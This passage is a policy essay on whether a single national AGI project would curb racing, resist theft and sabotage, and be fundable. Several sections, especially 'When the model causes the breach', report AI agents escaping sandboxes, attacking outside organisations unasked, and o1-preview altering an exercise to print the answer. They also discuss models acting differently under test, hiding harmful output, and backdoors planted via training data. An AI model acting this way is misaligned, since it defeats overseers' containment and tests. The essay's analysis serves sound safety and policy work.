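Armstrong and colleagues mention some other simplifications in their model: teams might have different levels of enmity, know only roughly how skilled the others are, or adjust their safety over time instead of choosing it once. *To regulate or not* (2019) models the race as a series of rounds, in which careful developers pay an extra cost and move more slowly than careless ones, while the careless ones bear the risk themselves. With several rounds, a company that sees a rival slow down this year can respond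 by slowing down next year, which is impossible if everyone chooses once and in secret.

### The lead over China

In Forethought's research note, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson agree that a merger would reduce racing between western developers, but they doubt it would end the racing, because teams inside one project may still compete with each other. They find the effect on the race with China much harder to predict.

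The best argument for a merger is that it would let the American leader slow down for longer. A leader can slow down only until the next developer catches up, and at present that developer is usually American. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If the nearest American rival were three months behind and the nearest Chinese one nine months behind, the leading company could pause for three months without losing its lead, while a merged project could pause for nine. The project could pause for even longer if having everyone's chips also made it faster.

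The extra time would be short, though. Amodei wants a law barring companies from using a new model to develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. If China did not wait too, a lead of six to twelve months would cover two to six such waits.

The US lead over China might also fail to grow. Forethought expects a single project to be more bureaucratic and perhaps less inventive than several. China might merge its own developers in response, and might do so faster than the United States. The Soviet Union built its own atomic bomb rather than accept an American monopoly. Forethought's best guess is that racing between the two countries would probably intensify, though it says China might not have enough computing power to speed up much.

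Political pressure could keep a project from using even a large lead to pause. If Congress funds the project to beat China, the project's leaders may find it hard to justify stopping work while China continues. I find this the most worrying point on the list, because allowing a pause is the main purpose of the lead. I find it hard to imagine a project pausing for long if its founders respond to worries about losing control as Kuiken did, by saying they prefer American AGI to Chinese AGI.

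Supporters of racing sometimes describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that racing makes the other side more likely to race, and that its benefits may be smaller than people think. If China's choice depends on America's, American leaders may be choosing between a world where both countries race and one where both are more careful.

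### Sabotage

China might also try to stop an American project instead of outrunning it. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would see a rival's bid for a monopoly on superintelligence as a threat to its survival, and would sabotage it. The sabotage could begin with spying and cyberattacks that ruin training runs, and go as far as bombing data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hope the threat of sabotage would deter either side from making such a bid.

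If rivals would try to deter a secret national AGI project by threatening to attack it, such a project is a bad way to avoid conflict. But deterrence works only if each side knows what would provoke an attack, and AI progress is much harder to observe than a missile launch. A country that attacked too early might start a war over an ordinary training run, and if it waited too long, the other side might already have copied the weights to several places. Bombing data centres in a country with nuclear weapons would be extremely dangerous, so American leaders might not believe a rival's threat to do it.

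The argument also partly applies without a merger. Chinese leaders could be just as alarmed by a private American company that was close to superintelligence and had Pentagon contracts. A merger would make the attempt to build superintelligence more obvious and give China fewer targets to attack. But Forethought's example of Chinese interference, a blockade of Taiwan, would cut off chips to five American companies as well as to one project.

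Bostrom would rather reduce the motive for sabotage by letting rival countries buy shares in the developer. He thinks rivals would have stronger reasons to build their own AGI under an American Manhattan Project than under his plan. But he admits that shares are not enough to make rivals give up at present, and might only make them hurry less unless it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was likely to end in disaster. I think that is about right, because a dividend would not reassure a government that expected the other side to have a decisive military advantage.

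### Competition over safety

Competition can also make developers more careful, which Amodei has called a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how this works in recruiting. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that something similar sometimes happens with customers and the media. A single project would lose this pressure, since unhappy researchers would have nowhere else to go.

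Amodei has an obvious interest in believing this, because it is the reason he gives for running an AI company. He also concedes that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible, and that this is not worth it if even the most responsible company is not nearly careful enough.

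The two kinds of competition probably affect different sorts of safety work. Companies have good reasons to copy practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits, such as publishing research. They have much less reason to copy practices that would delay them by months, which matter most in an argument about racing. So the best evidence would be a case in which a company accepted a delay for safety and its rivals did the same.

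### The slowdowns of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

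That month, a group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, although nobody had asked them to. In September, Amodei gave two reasons to slow down, the attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

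A company can endorse a slower pace without slowing down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) noted that the companies could in theory slow down whenever they liked, but faced pressure from competitors, investors, and a White House that did not want to lose its lead over China. Even so, two of the companies then stopped some of their work.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The company set teams of agents to attack its defences, and the agents escaped their restricted environments and reached the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Later that month, two outside groups, METR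 and Redwood Research, said they had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's pause is better evidence, because Amodei says that no incident forced it. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It also stopped using each new frontier model for research on later models for the first 14 days, except for safety work. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company is moving more than 100 people from capabilities work to safety and security. The delay is partial because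 smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic had also just raised $81.3 billion in a public share sale, so it could afford to wait more easily than a smaller company.

Six weeks is a real sacrifice if rivals are only a few months behind, but there is little sign that the others followed. Freedom Bunker reported that Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. In November, Wang, now Meta's head of AI, warned that people could lose control of self-improving systems. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noticed that Wang did not say Meta would slow down.

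Rivals can slow down without merging, at least for days or weeks. Nobody has shown that they can do it together, or for the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. Amodei himself does not think they can. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports his argument that the limits should be law because one company that refuses could endanger the public. Some kinds of coordination would also be legally difficult without the government's support. A merger would avoid the need for rivals to agree, but it would also need the government's permission.

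By early December, 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law to slow the companies down, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, had dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and start-ups cannot. Amodei says Anthropic will extend its delay in January if it is not satisfied with its progress. Its rivals may be well ahead by then, which would make extending the delay a harder decision than the one it made in November.

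## Would cleared staff and a closed site prevent theft and accidents?

If a spy stole the model's weights for China, a project nine months ahead would lose its lead, and with it the chance to pause safely. This is one reason supporters of a single project often want it to vet its staff and keep them on a closed site. Those measures would make theft harder but do less to prevent accidents, because vetting is meant to catch disloyal or unreliable people, and an AI system can do harm even when everyone working on it is loyal.

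### How a clearance works

In the United States, a person can get a security clearance only if a government agency, or a company working for one, sponsors them for a job that involves secrets. The applicant then fills in a long questionnaire about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, travel, debts, drug use and any criminal record. Investigators compare the answers with police, court and credit records. For a top-secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them, such as colleagues and neighbours.

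An official called an adjudicator then decides the case using national guidelines on matters including allegiance, foreign influence, money, alcohol, drugs, crime and the handling of protected information. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, so a person may well pass despite an old debt they have paid off, but may fail if they lied about it.

Cleared staff used to go years between investigations. The government has been replacing those periodic checks with continuous vetting, in which computers keep searching criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to events such as an arrest or a bankruptcy. Staff may read a secret at their clearance level only if they have a "need to know", meaning that their work requires the information.

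These checks are good at finding problems that leave records. Debts can make a person easier to bribe, relatives abroad can make them easier to threaten, and past dishonesty is some guide to future dishonesty. But a person can pass honestly and change loyalties three years later, and continuous vetting will detect the change only if it leaves a trace. The Manhattan Project vetted its scientists and still employed Soviet spies. Clearance also doesn't test competence. An engineer who passes every check can still set up a server wrongly or badly misjudge whether a model is safe to run.

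A top-secret clearance also commonly takes many months. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) reports complaints from intelligence professionals that the process takes too long and ignores useful information, some of it freely available online. One specialist in background checks said that a crime recorded in one county may stay unknown if the person moves. Harris and Harris put security first and want strict vetting, but they think private firms could do much of it faster and better than the ordinary clearance process, with the government certifying the results.

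### What the highest security demands

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, sets out the usual standard for protecting model weights. It draws on interviews with 32 specialists from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers it could probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
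|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls, multifactor login, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Encrypted weights, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying harder, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, integrity tests for staff, four layers |
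| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence, eight layers |

RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would stop most such operations. Even so, RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that organisations would probably need help from national security agencies to do so. It also thought that standard methods could not protect any internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

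A company with customers has to keep its model online, whereas a project with no outside users can protect its model by disconnecting it. RAND thought new hardware might eventually let a developer serve customers while keeping the model isolated, but that hardware had yet to be designed.

The specialists largely agreed about the first two levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. Some also wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, but others thought such a large cut was unnecessary or impractical.

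In March, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of a more detailed design for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. They wrote it for a non-profit task force that wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They plan for a state-backed attack equivalent to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion.

Their network has no connection to the outside world. The weights are held in smaller "enclaves" within it, each confined to one building and running only code that staff have tested and signed. The connection out of an enclave is too slow to carry the weights away quickly. A model with two terabytes of weights, or 16 trillion bits, would take about four and a half hours to move at a billion bits a second but 185 days at a million, which gives guards much longer to notice. RAND's specialists disagreed strongly about such limits because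 some thought the limits would also cripple legitimate work.

The buildings would follow the American rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence. Entrances would have double doors to stop an intruder from following someone in. Shielding would block the electromagnetic signals that computers give off, because a spy outside could use them to work out what the computers are doing. Staff would be divided into five tiers, and only the top tier could enter the most sensitive areas without an escort. Even they would work in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as the closest a private organisation can feasibly come to government clearances. They leave open whether it would be enough without the government's help.

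None of this requires a single project, because several companies could each build such a site. Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, for contributing.

### Secrets in people's heads

A slow connection protects weights because they are large, but it doesn't protect an idea about how to train a model. Current and former researchers at leading companies told Harris and Harris that one such idea could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal this kind of knowledge, which can leak through code, documents, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

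Vetting is more valuable for protecting ideas than for protecting weights. Engineers can design a room that makes it very hard to carry out two terabytes of weights, but staff still know the ideas when they go home. The best defences are to employ trustworthy people and to tell each of them less, though both have drawbacks.

### Could the United States secure such a project?

Harris and Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year on this question and interviewed more than 100 people, including AI researchers, intelligence officers, data-centre executives and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they and former special-forces operators toured a data centre worth about $2 billion. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a vital component, and the site's security head estimated that repairs would take at least six months. Blocking that attack would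 cost a few hundred thousand dollars, so the owners had apparently overlooked the danger rather than decided that protection was too expensive.

Other weaknesses are harder to fix. Many data-centre parts come from China, and some have no other supplier. One Taiwanese firm makes 70% of the world's supply of a small chip that monitors servers and has privileged access to them, so the chip is an attractive target for tampering. Harris and Harris conclude that nobody could bring an existing data centre up to the necessary standard, so a project would need a new one. A security specialist told them that reaching even SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years. They still think the United States could do all of this if it started soon.

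Their earlier work and views bear on how to weigh this. They had already co-written *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan for the State Department to review. They think a race with China to superintelligence has already begun, and they want the United States to win it by a large margin. They leave open whether the government should own the project, but most of the specialists they consulted doubted that it could run one well from day to day.

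Readers cannot check much of the evidence, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and the public version has many redactions. The claim that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory rests partly on a former defence official's judgement, which may well be right, given how much China would gain, but is not proof. The data-centre attack is better supported, because an attacker and a defender each described their side. Both findings are more than a year old, and companies may have fixed some of the problems since then.

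Harris and Harris say that guards and walls cannot protect the project by themselves, so the project should also disrupt Chinese AI projects from the beginning. This might slow theft, but it would also give China another reason to sabotage the American project and make any agreement to pause harder to reach.

### One target or several

If five companies each had a 10% chance of losing their weights to a spy in a given year, and the thefts were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41% (1 − 0.9^5). A single project could be four times as likely as any one company to lose its weights, a 40% chance, and the total risk would still be slightly lower.

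This arithmetic favours a single project too much. If the five companies use the same chips and software, one flaw may expose them all. In the extreme case, where thieves could steal from either all five or none, the chance of a theft would be 10%, the same as for one company. A thief might also get only the weakest company's model, which would usually be less harmful than the best one. A merged project with everyone's chips and researchers would probably have a better model to steal.

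Forethought points out that a single project would have more money for security and readier access to government expertise. But some weaknesses grow with an organisation's size, so a project with more people and buildings than the companies it replaced might be harder to protect. Attackers might also start sooner, leaving less time to finish the defences. The government could also offer its expertise to several companies, or require them all to meet a high security standard.

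A merger would probably stop more thefts by criminals and small states, because they can't respond to better security by spending a billion dollars. China could, and a single American project would give it a stronger motive to steal. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to limit the spread of dangerous models in general than to keep them from China. The benefit of stopping weaker attackers may be growing. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo expects AI models to make attackers with few resources more dangerous, so more of them could steal from a poorly defended company.

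A single project would be easier to stop by sabotage than five companies, because four could carry on if someone wrecked the fifth's data centres. If someone wrecked the project's main site, work would stop or move somewhere less secure, where theft is easier. The project could spread out over several sites, but intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that spies could tap the links between them. Thiergart and colleagues would allow encrypted links, though they are unsure whether these would withstand the best attackers. The project could not hide either, since everyone Harris and Harris consulted agreed that its electricity use would reveal it.

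### The cost in researchers

Ordinary American security clearances are limited to citizens, and many of the people who build American AI were born abroad. Harris and Harris quote one senior researcher at a leading laboratory, who estimated that "well over 50%" of its researchers were foreign-born and that "a pretty high portion" of its employees were Chinese nationals.

Being foreign-born does not by itself rule anyone out, because naturalised citizens can hold clearances. But if a laboratory had 1,000 researchers, including 550 born abroad, and 220 of those had become citizens, a citizens-only rule would exclude the other 330. That is about a third of the staff, before any checks on debts or criminal records. The real share could be higher or lower, but losing even half that share would seriously hurt a project trying to stay ahead.

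A smaller programme, the Limited Access Authorization, lets some foreigners work with certain secrets, and Harris and Harris want to expand it greatly. They worry about Chinese researchers in particular because Chinese intelligence officers put pressure on people through their families, for example by blocking a relative's medical care or career. They say this also happens to some American citizens of Chinese origin. Someone in that position is a potential victim and has done nothing wrong. If the project turned all such people away, it would lose many loyal researchers, and some might take what they know to a laboratory in China.

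Others would decline to join because of the conditions. Harris and Harris want remote sites, searches of personal phones and close surveillance. They suspect that many of the best researchers would accept this, because those researchers see AI as a calling and would hate to be left out. That is plausible for people who want to build superintelligence as soon as possible, but less clear for people who care mainly about safety, who might regard a secret race with China as the thing they were trying to prevent.

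### What compartments do to safety work

Dividing a project into compartments limits what one spy can steal, but it also makes problems harder for honest staff to notice. Suppose one team finds that a model behaves differently when it can tell it is being tested, while another relies on those same tests to decide whether the model is ready. Each team's work looks fine by itself, so someone has to see both results to realise that the tests might be worthless.

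Safety researchers also need unusually deep access to the model. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, requires the weights themselves, so in Thiergart and colleagues' design it takes place inside the enclaves. If only 20 people could use the weights, each place given to a safety researcher would leave one fewer for the people training the model. RAND recommends building software interfaces that let researchers run experiments without being able to copy anything, and a good one could ease this shortage of places.

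*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a separate team for each promising approach to safety, because nobody knows which will work. The teams would meet regularly to compare results, and could merge if one approach looked best. A secret project could do this if its safety staff had clearance to see across compartments. But independent academics could not repeat the experiments, so the project would have to find its own mistakes.

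Competing companies also keep secrets from one another, so a closed project should be compared with an industry that is already secretive. Researchers at some companies told Harris and Harris that their employers would not let them share concerns with the government. A single project could in principle let all its safety researchers see one another's work, which no group of competing companies does now. Whether secrecy helps or harms safety work therefore depends heavily on which staff the project allows to see which work.

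### When the model causes the breach

Disloyal staff had little to do with the breaches of 2026. OpenAI's AI agents carried out the July attack on Hugging Face, and the same month Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations during tests that people had misconfigured. Background checks look for debts, lies and foreign ties, which explain neither case, and cleared engineers also make configuration mistakes.

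Isolation would have mattered much more. An agent on a network with no link to the outside cannot attack a company on the internet. But the isolation has to be physical. Many test environments rely on software to contain the model, and a wrong setting can leave a gap. Harris and Harris describe a small early case in which a hacking exercise failed to start properly. OpenAI's o1-preview model scanned the network and found a control system that its testers had left exposed. It used that system to start a new copy of the exercise, which it altered to print the answer.

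Even a physically separate network must take in training data, and Thiergart and colleagues say no current method can reliably detect malicious material that a sophisticated attacker has hidden in it. Code and research results eventually go out, and a capable model might conceal something harmful in them. It could also sabotage work inside the network or persuade a staff member to help it. Harris and Harris suggest that once models become persuasive enough, nobody should use one alone. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a distinct kind of insider threat. They think many defences against spies would also work against it, but their draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

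Vetting does help against one risk, that someone makes the model misbehave on purpose. A spy who could alter the training data might plant a hidden instruction, and the project could then build a powerful system that obeyed a foreign government. Vetting would not help if the model developed unwanted goals from ordinary training by honest people.

A company can run its riskiest tests on an isolated network without merging with anyone or requiring clearances. This makes the work somewhat slower and less convenient, which is harder for a company to accept when it has competitors.

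### Should any project be exempt from a ban?

Most designs for an exclusive project would ban training models above some limit but exempt the project itself. Some supporters of the ban object to the exemption. They argue that the limit exists because nobody, whether at OpenAI or an international laboratory, knows how to build AGI safely. If models just above the limit are harmless, governments will want to build their own, and it will be hard to justify stopping them. If those models might escape human control, they might escape from the exempt project too, because guards and clearances do not change how a model behaves. A ban with no exceptions may also be easier to defend, because no country has to trust another's experts to build models that it may not build itself.

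Specialists disagree about how hard it would be to control a superintelligent AI. Harris and Harris spoke to 12 current or former researchers at leading companies, most of whom put the chance of losing control between 10% and 80%. Twelve people are not a representative sample, and the wide range mostly reflects how little anyone knows. But even a 10% chance is an enormous risk, and security clearances would not reduce it.

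The best reply is that danger depends on how people build AI as well as on what they build. A project that advances in small steps, tests each model on an isolated network and stops when it sees warning signs should be safer than several companies hurrying to release products. It might also discover how to make AI safe, and a complete ban on large models could delay that discovery. *Safety Features* recommends that a government project keep measuring how hard alignment is and be ready to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence is bad.

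This works only if the warning signs appear in time. A model that behaved well until it was able to escape would not give any, and a mistake at that stage might be impossible to reverse. MAGIC would address this by waiting for a proof of safety before building each more powerful model. If it kept to that rule, it would differ little from a complete ban until someone found a proof, and the objection would be much weaker. Its member governments would have to keep paying for a laboratory that might build nothing more powerful for years, while knowing they had the chips to try.

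## Would a non-profit or government owner build AGI differently, and could it pay?

A laboratory that waits for a proof of safety might have nothing to sell for years. Most investors would lose patience, which is one reason to prefer a non-profit or government owner. Either could in principle wait, but it would first have to find the money, and frontier AI now costs billions of dollars a year.

### What changes when nobody can take the profit

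A non-profit may not pay its surplus to owners, so it has to save the money or spend it on its purpose. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that this rule is most useful when buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. For example, someone who gives money to feed a family in another country doesn't see what the family receives. The owners of a for-profit business could send less food and keep the difference. Managers of a non-profit might waste the money or pay themselves too much, but they have less to gain from sending less food.

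Nursing homes are a good test of whether non-profit ownership makes a difference, because many residents are too ill to judge their care. In 2009 Vikram Comondore and colleagues reviewed 82 studies comparing non-profit and for-profit homes. All the statistically significant differences favoured non-profits in 40 studies and for-profits in three. The rest had mixed results, so non-profit ownership seems to help somewhat on average.

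Buyers also struggle to judge how safe a frontier model is. But Hansmann's argument is about buyers who don't get what they paid for, and most victims of an AI disaster would not be customers. A customer who fully understood the risk might still buy a cheap, dangerous model if nearly all the harm would fall on other people. A non-profit can make protecting those people its mission, but the ban on paying out profits does not require it to.

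Non-profit status removes pressure from investors who want returns, but not from researchers who want credit, managers who want bigger budgets, or people who distrust the other developers and want to build AGI first. In 2015, before they founded OpenAI as a non-profit, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was coming anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Government ownership adds pressure to gain a national advantage, and pressure from officials who want results before the next election.

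A charter can have the opposite effect. OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. In the racing model, an organisation that meant this would have almost no enmity towards such a rival. However, OpenAI itself decides whether a rival qualifies.

### How OpenAI stopped being only a non-profit

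OpenAI received only about $130 million in donations, though its founders had announced $1 billion in pledges in 2015. Musk gave $38 million, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). In early 2018 he proposed taking control, either through a majority stake in a for-profit subsidiary or by merging OpenAI into his car company, Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board.

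In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control. It capped investors' returns at a fixed multiple of their investment (100 times for the first round), and any excess would go to the non-profit. A cap that high does little to weaken the profit motive in the early years, because an investor whose stake has grown to ten times the original investment still wants it to reach 100 times.

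OpenAI's non-profit board removed Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Almost all the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's later restructuring to this episode. The board had full legal control but still lost, because the staff could leave. Staff of an exclusive project would have no rival to join, so they would find it much harder to resist their board, whether the board was right or wrong.

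OpenAI then proposed to end the non-profit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed for a different plan. OpenAI completed a revised plan in October 2025. The business is now a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public mission alongside shareholders' interests. The caps on returns are gone. Microsoft (2025) put its own stake at roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26%, which OpenAI's chair, Taylor, valued at approximately $130 billion in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025).

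The Foundation thus exchanged a claim on all profits above the caps for a share of all profits. As a simplified example, suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $200 billion OpenAI paid out, and the non-profit to the rest.

| Total OpenAI pays out | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | Nothing | $52 billion |
| $270 billion | $70 billion | $70 billion |
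| $10 trillion | $9.8 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The real terms were more complicated, and the Foundation will also get more shares if the company reaches a certain valuation. Still, the change probably costs the Foundation most if AGI is as valuable as OpenAI hopes.

### Who controls OpenAI now

On paper, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the company. It alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. When those directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The California Attorney General (2025) also made the non-profit's control part of a signed agreement. According to *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, the Foundation must give both attorneys general 21 days' notice before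 it accepts any limit on its governance rights.

Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, points out that the non-profit once had management-level control of the whole business but now has it only for safety and security. The non-profit also now shares the power to dismiss directors. Delaware required just two of the Foundation's directors, including the safety committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The others can sit on both boards, which means supervising themselves.

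Robert Weissman, of the campaign group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. The removal of Altman is at most a weak counterexample, because it lasted only five days.

Although the Foundation cannot pay dividends, it also has a financial reason to let OpenAI hurry. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report on the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. The Foundation had assets of about $167 billion at the end of that year, nearly all of them in OpenAI, and had given away about $41 million. It got its stake only in October, and it has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society more resilient to AI. If delaying a model for safety cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the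 Foundation would lose about $17 billion, roughly 400 times what it gave away in 2025.

Musk, who started the rival company xAI in 2023, sued to undo OpenAI's move away from its non-profit structure. The court had to decide whether Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had created a charitable trust in their dealings with Musk, and whether they later violated it (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI denied ever promising to remain a non-profit. After a three-week trial, an advisory jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict did not settle whether the founders had broken a trust, people who give money to a non-profit laboratory still can't be sure how firmly the law would hold it to its purpose.

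### Non-profits with smaller ambitions

LawZero and Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI) are still non-profits, but neither tries to match the frontier companies' spending. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. He wants to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts things without pursuing goals of its own, and that could act as a check on other systems. Ai2, which Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started in 2014, publishes its models with their code and training data so that other researchers can study how they work. In August 2025, the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised Ai2 $152 million over five years.

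For-profit laboratories with little to sell have raised far more. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 new research laboratories that together raised $23 billion, although less than 35% had a commercial product. One of them, Safe Superintelligence, says a safe superintelligence will be its only product, and it has raised $8 billion, more than 250 times what LawZero started with. Investors evidently can be patient if they expect an enormous reward, but it is unclear whether they would stay patient while a rival overtook them.

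### A public laboratory with private managers

A government can own a laboratory and hire a private organisation to run it, as the United States has often done since the Second World War.

One arrangement is the federally funded research and development centre. A university, non-profit or company runs the centre, which does long-term research for a government agency. For example, MIT runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department. These centres have access to secret and commercially sensitive information that ordinary contractors don't. In return, they must avoid conflicts of interest and may not compete with companies for federal contracts. At least every five years, the agency reviews whether it still needs the centre.

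In a government-owned, contractor-operated laboratory, the government owns the site and equipment, and a contractor employs the staff. Most of the Energy Department's national laboratories work this way. Staff who handle secrets still need government clearances, so these laboratories already combine a public purpose, private management and vetted staff.

A contractor may even run a government laboratory without profit, as the telephone company AT&T did at Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons. AT&T took over Sandia at President Truman's request in 1949 and ran it until 1993. The government covered its costs but paid no profit or fee. Patriotism may not have been AT&T's only motive, because the Justice Department had filed an antitrust suit against it earlier in 1949. When AT&T left, the defence company Martin Marietta took over for a fee, and the laboratory kept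 operating. OpenAI's board could not change leaders as safely in 2023, because it risked losing the staff if it dismissed the chief executive.

An AI company would have a greater conflict of interest as the contractor than AT&T did. AT&T had no use for bomb parts in its telephone business, but a company running a national AGI laboratory would learn things worth billions to it in its own products. A university would have less of a conflict but would know less about training frontier models.

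Matching companies' pay would also be a problem. In 2024 the government generally reimbursed contractors for no more than $646,000 of one employee's annual pay, though agencies could make exceptions for scientists and engineers. AI companies have reportedly offered a few researchers packages worth over $100 million.

### What frontier AI costs

Altman said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. Besides the final training run, a developer pays for experiments, failed runs and the computing power that serves customers. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus shows spending of $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion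 of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models.

The table compares this with some public budgets. The sums are rough, and some are plans or estimates.

| What the money pays for | Amount per year |
|---|---|
| Ai2's grant from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia | $30 million |
| CERN | Under $2 billion |
| The whole US National Science Foundation | $9 billion |
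| The think-tank plan for a European "CERN for AI" | €10–12 billion |
| Anthropic's compute, at its rate in early 2026 | $18 billion |
| Anthropic's five largest compute deals, once delivered | $103 billion |
| A US project with the Apollo programme's peak share of GDP | $244 billion |

Tom's Hardware calculated the $103 billion as an average over the life of the deals. The total is less certain because Anthropic redacted it. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites press estimates of $518 billion and $807 billion, which count different things.

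The last row comes from Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of how large a national project could get. At its peak, the Apollo program took about 0.8% of American GDP. Epoch AI estimated that the same share today, $244 billion, could pay for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, or 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 used. The project would also need to get the chips and electricity in time. The United States could afford this, since $244 billion is about 3.5% of what the federal government spends in a year, but CERN and the National Science Foundation have far smaller budgets.

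The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, connects the Energy Department's supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI on them. Federal agencies have committed about $5 billion to it, less than Anthropic spent on training, research and internal use in six months. Joel Thayer, who advises the America First Policy Institute, wrote in Townhall (2026) that several leading AI developers had also committed $2.4 billion worth of compute. If he is right, the government's main AI science programme relies heavily on companies that a single project would absorb or shut down.

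### Could customers pay for it?

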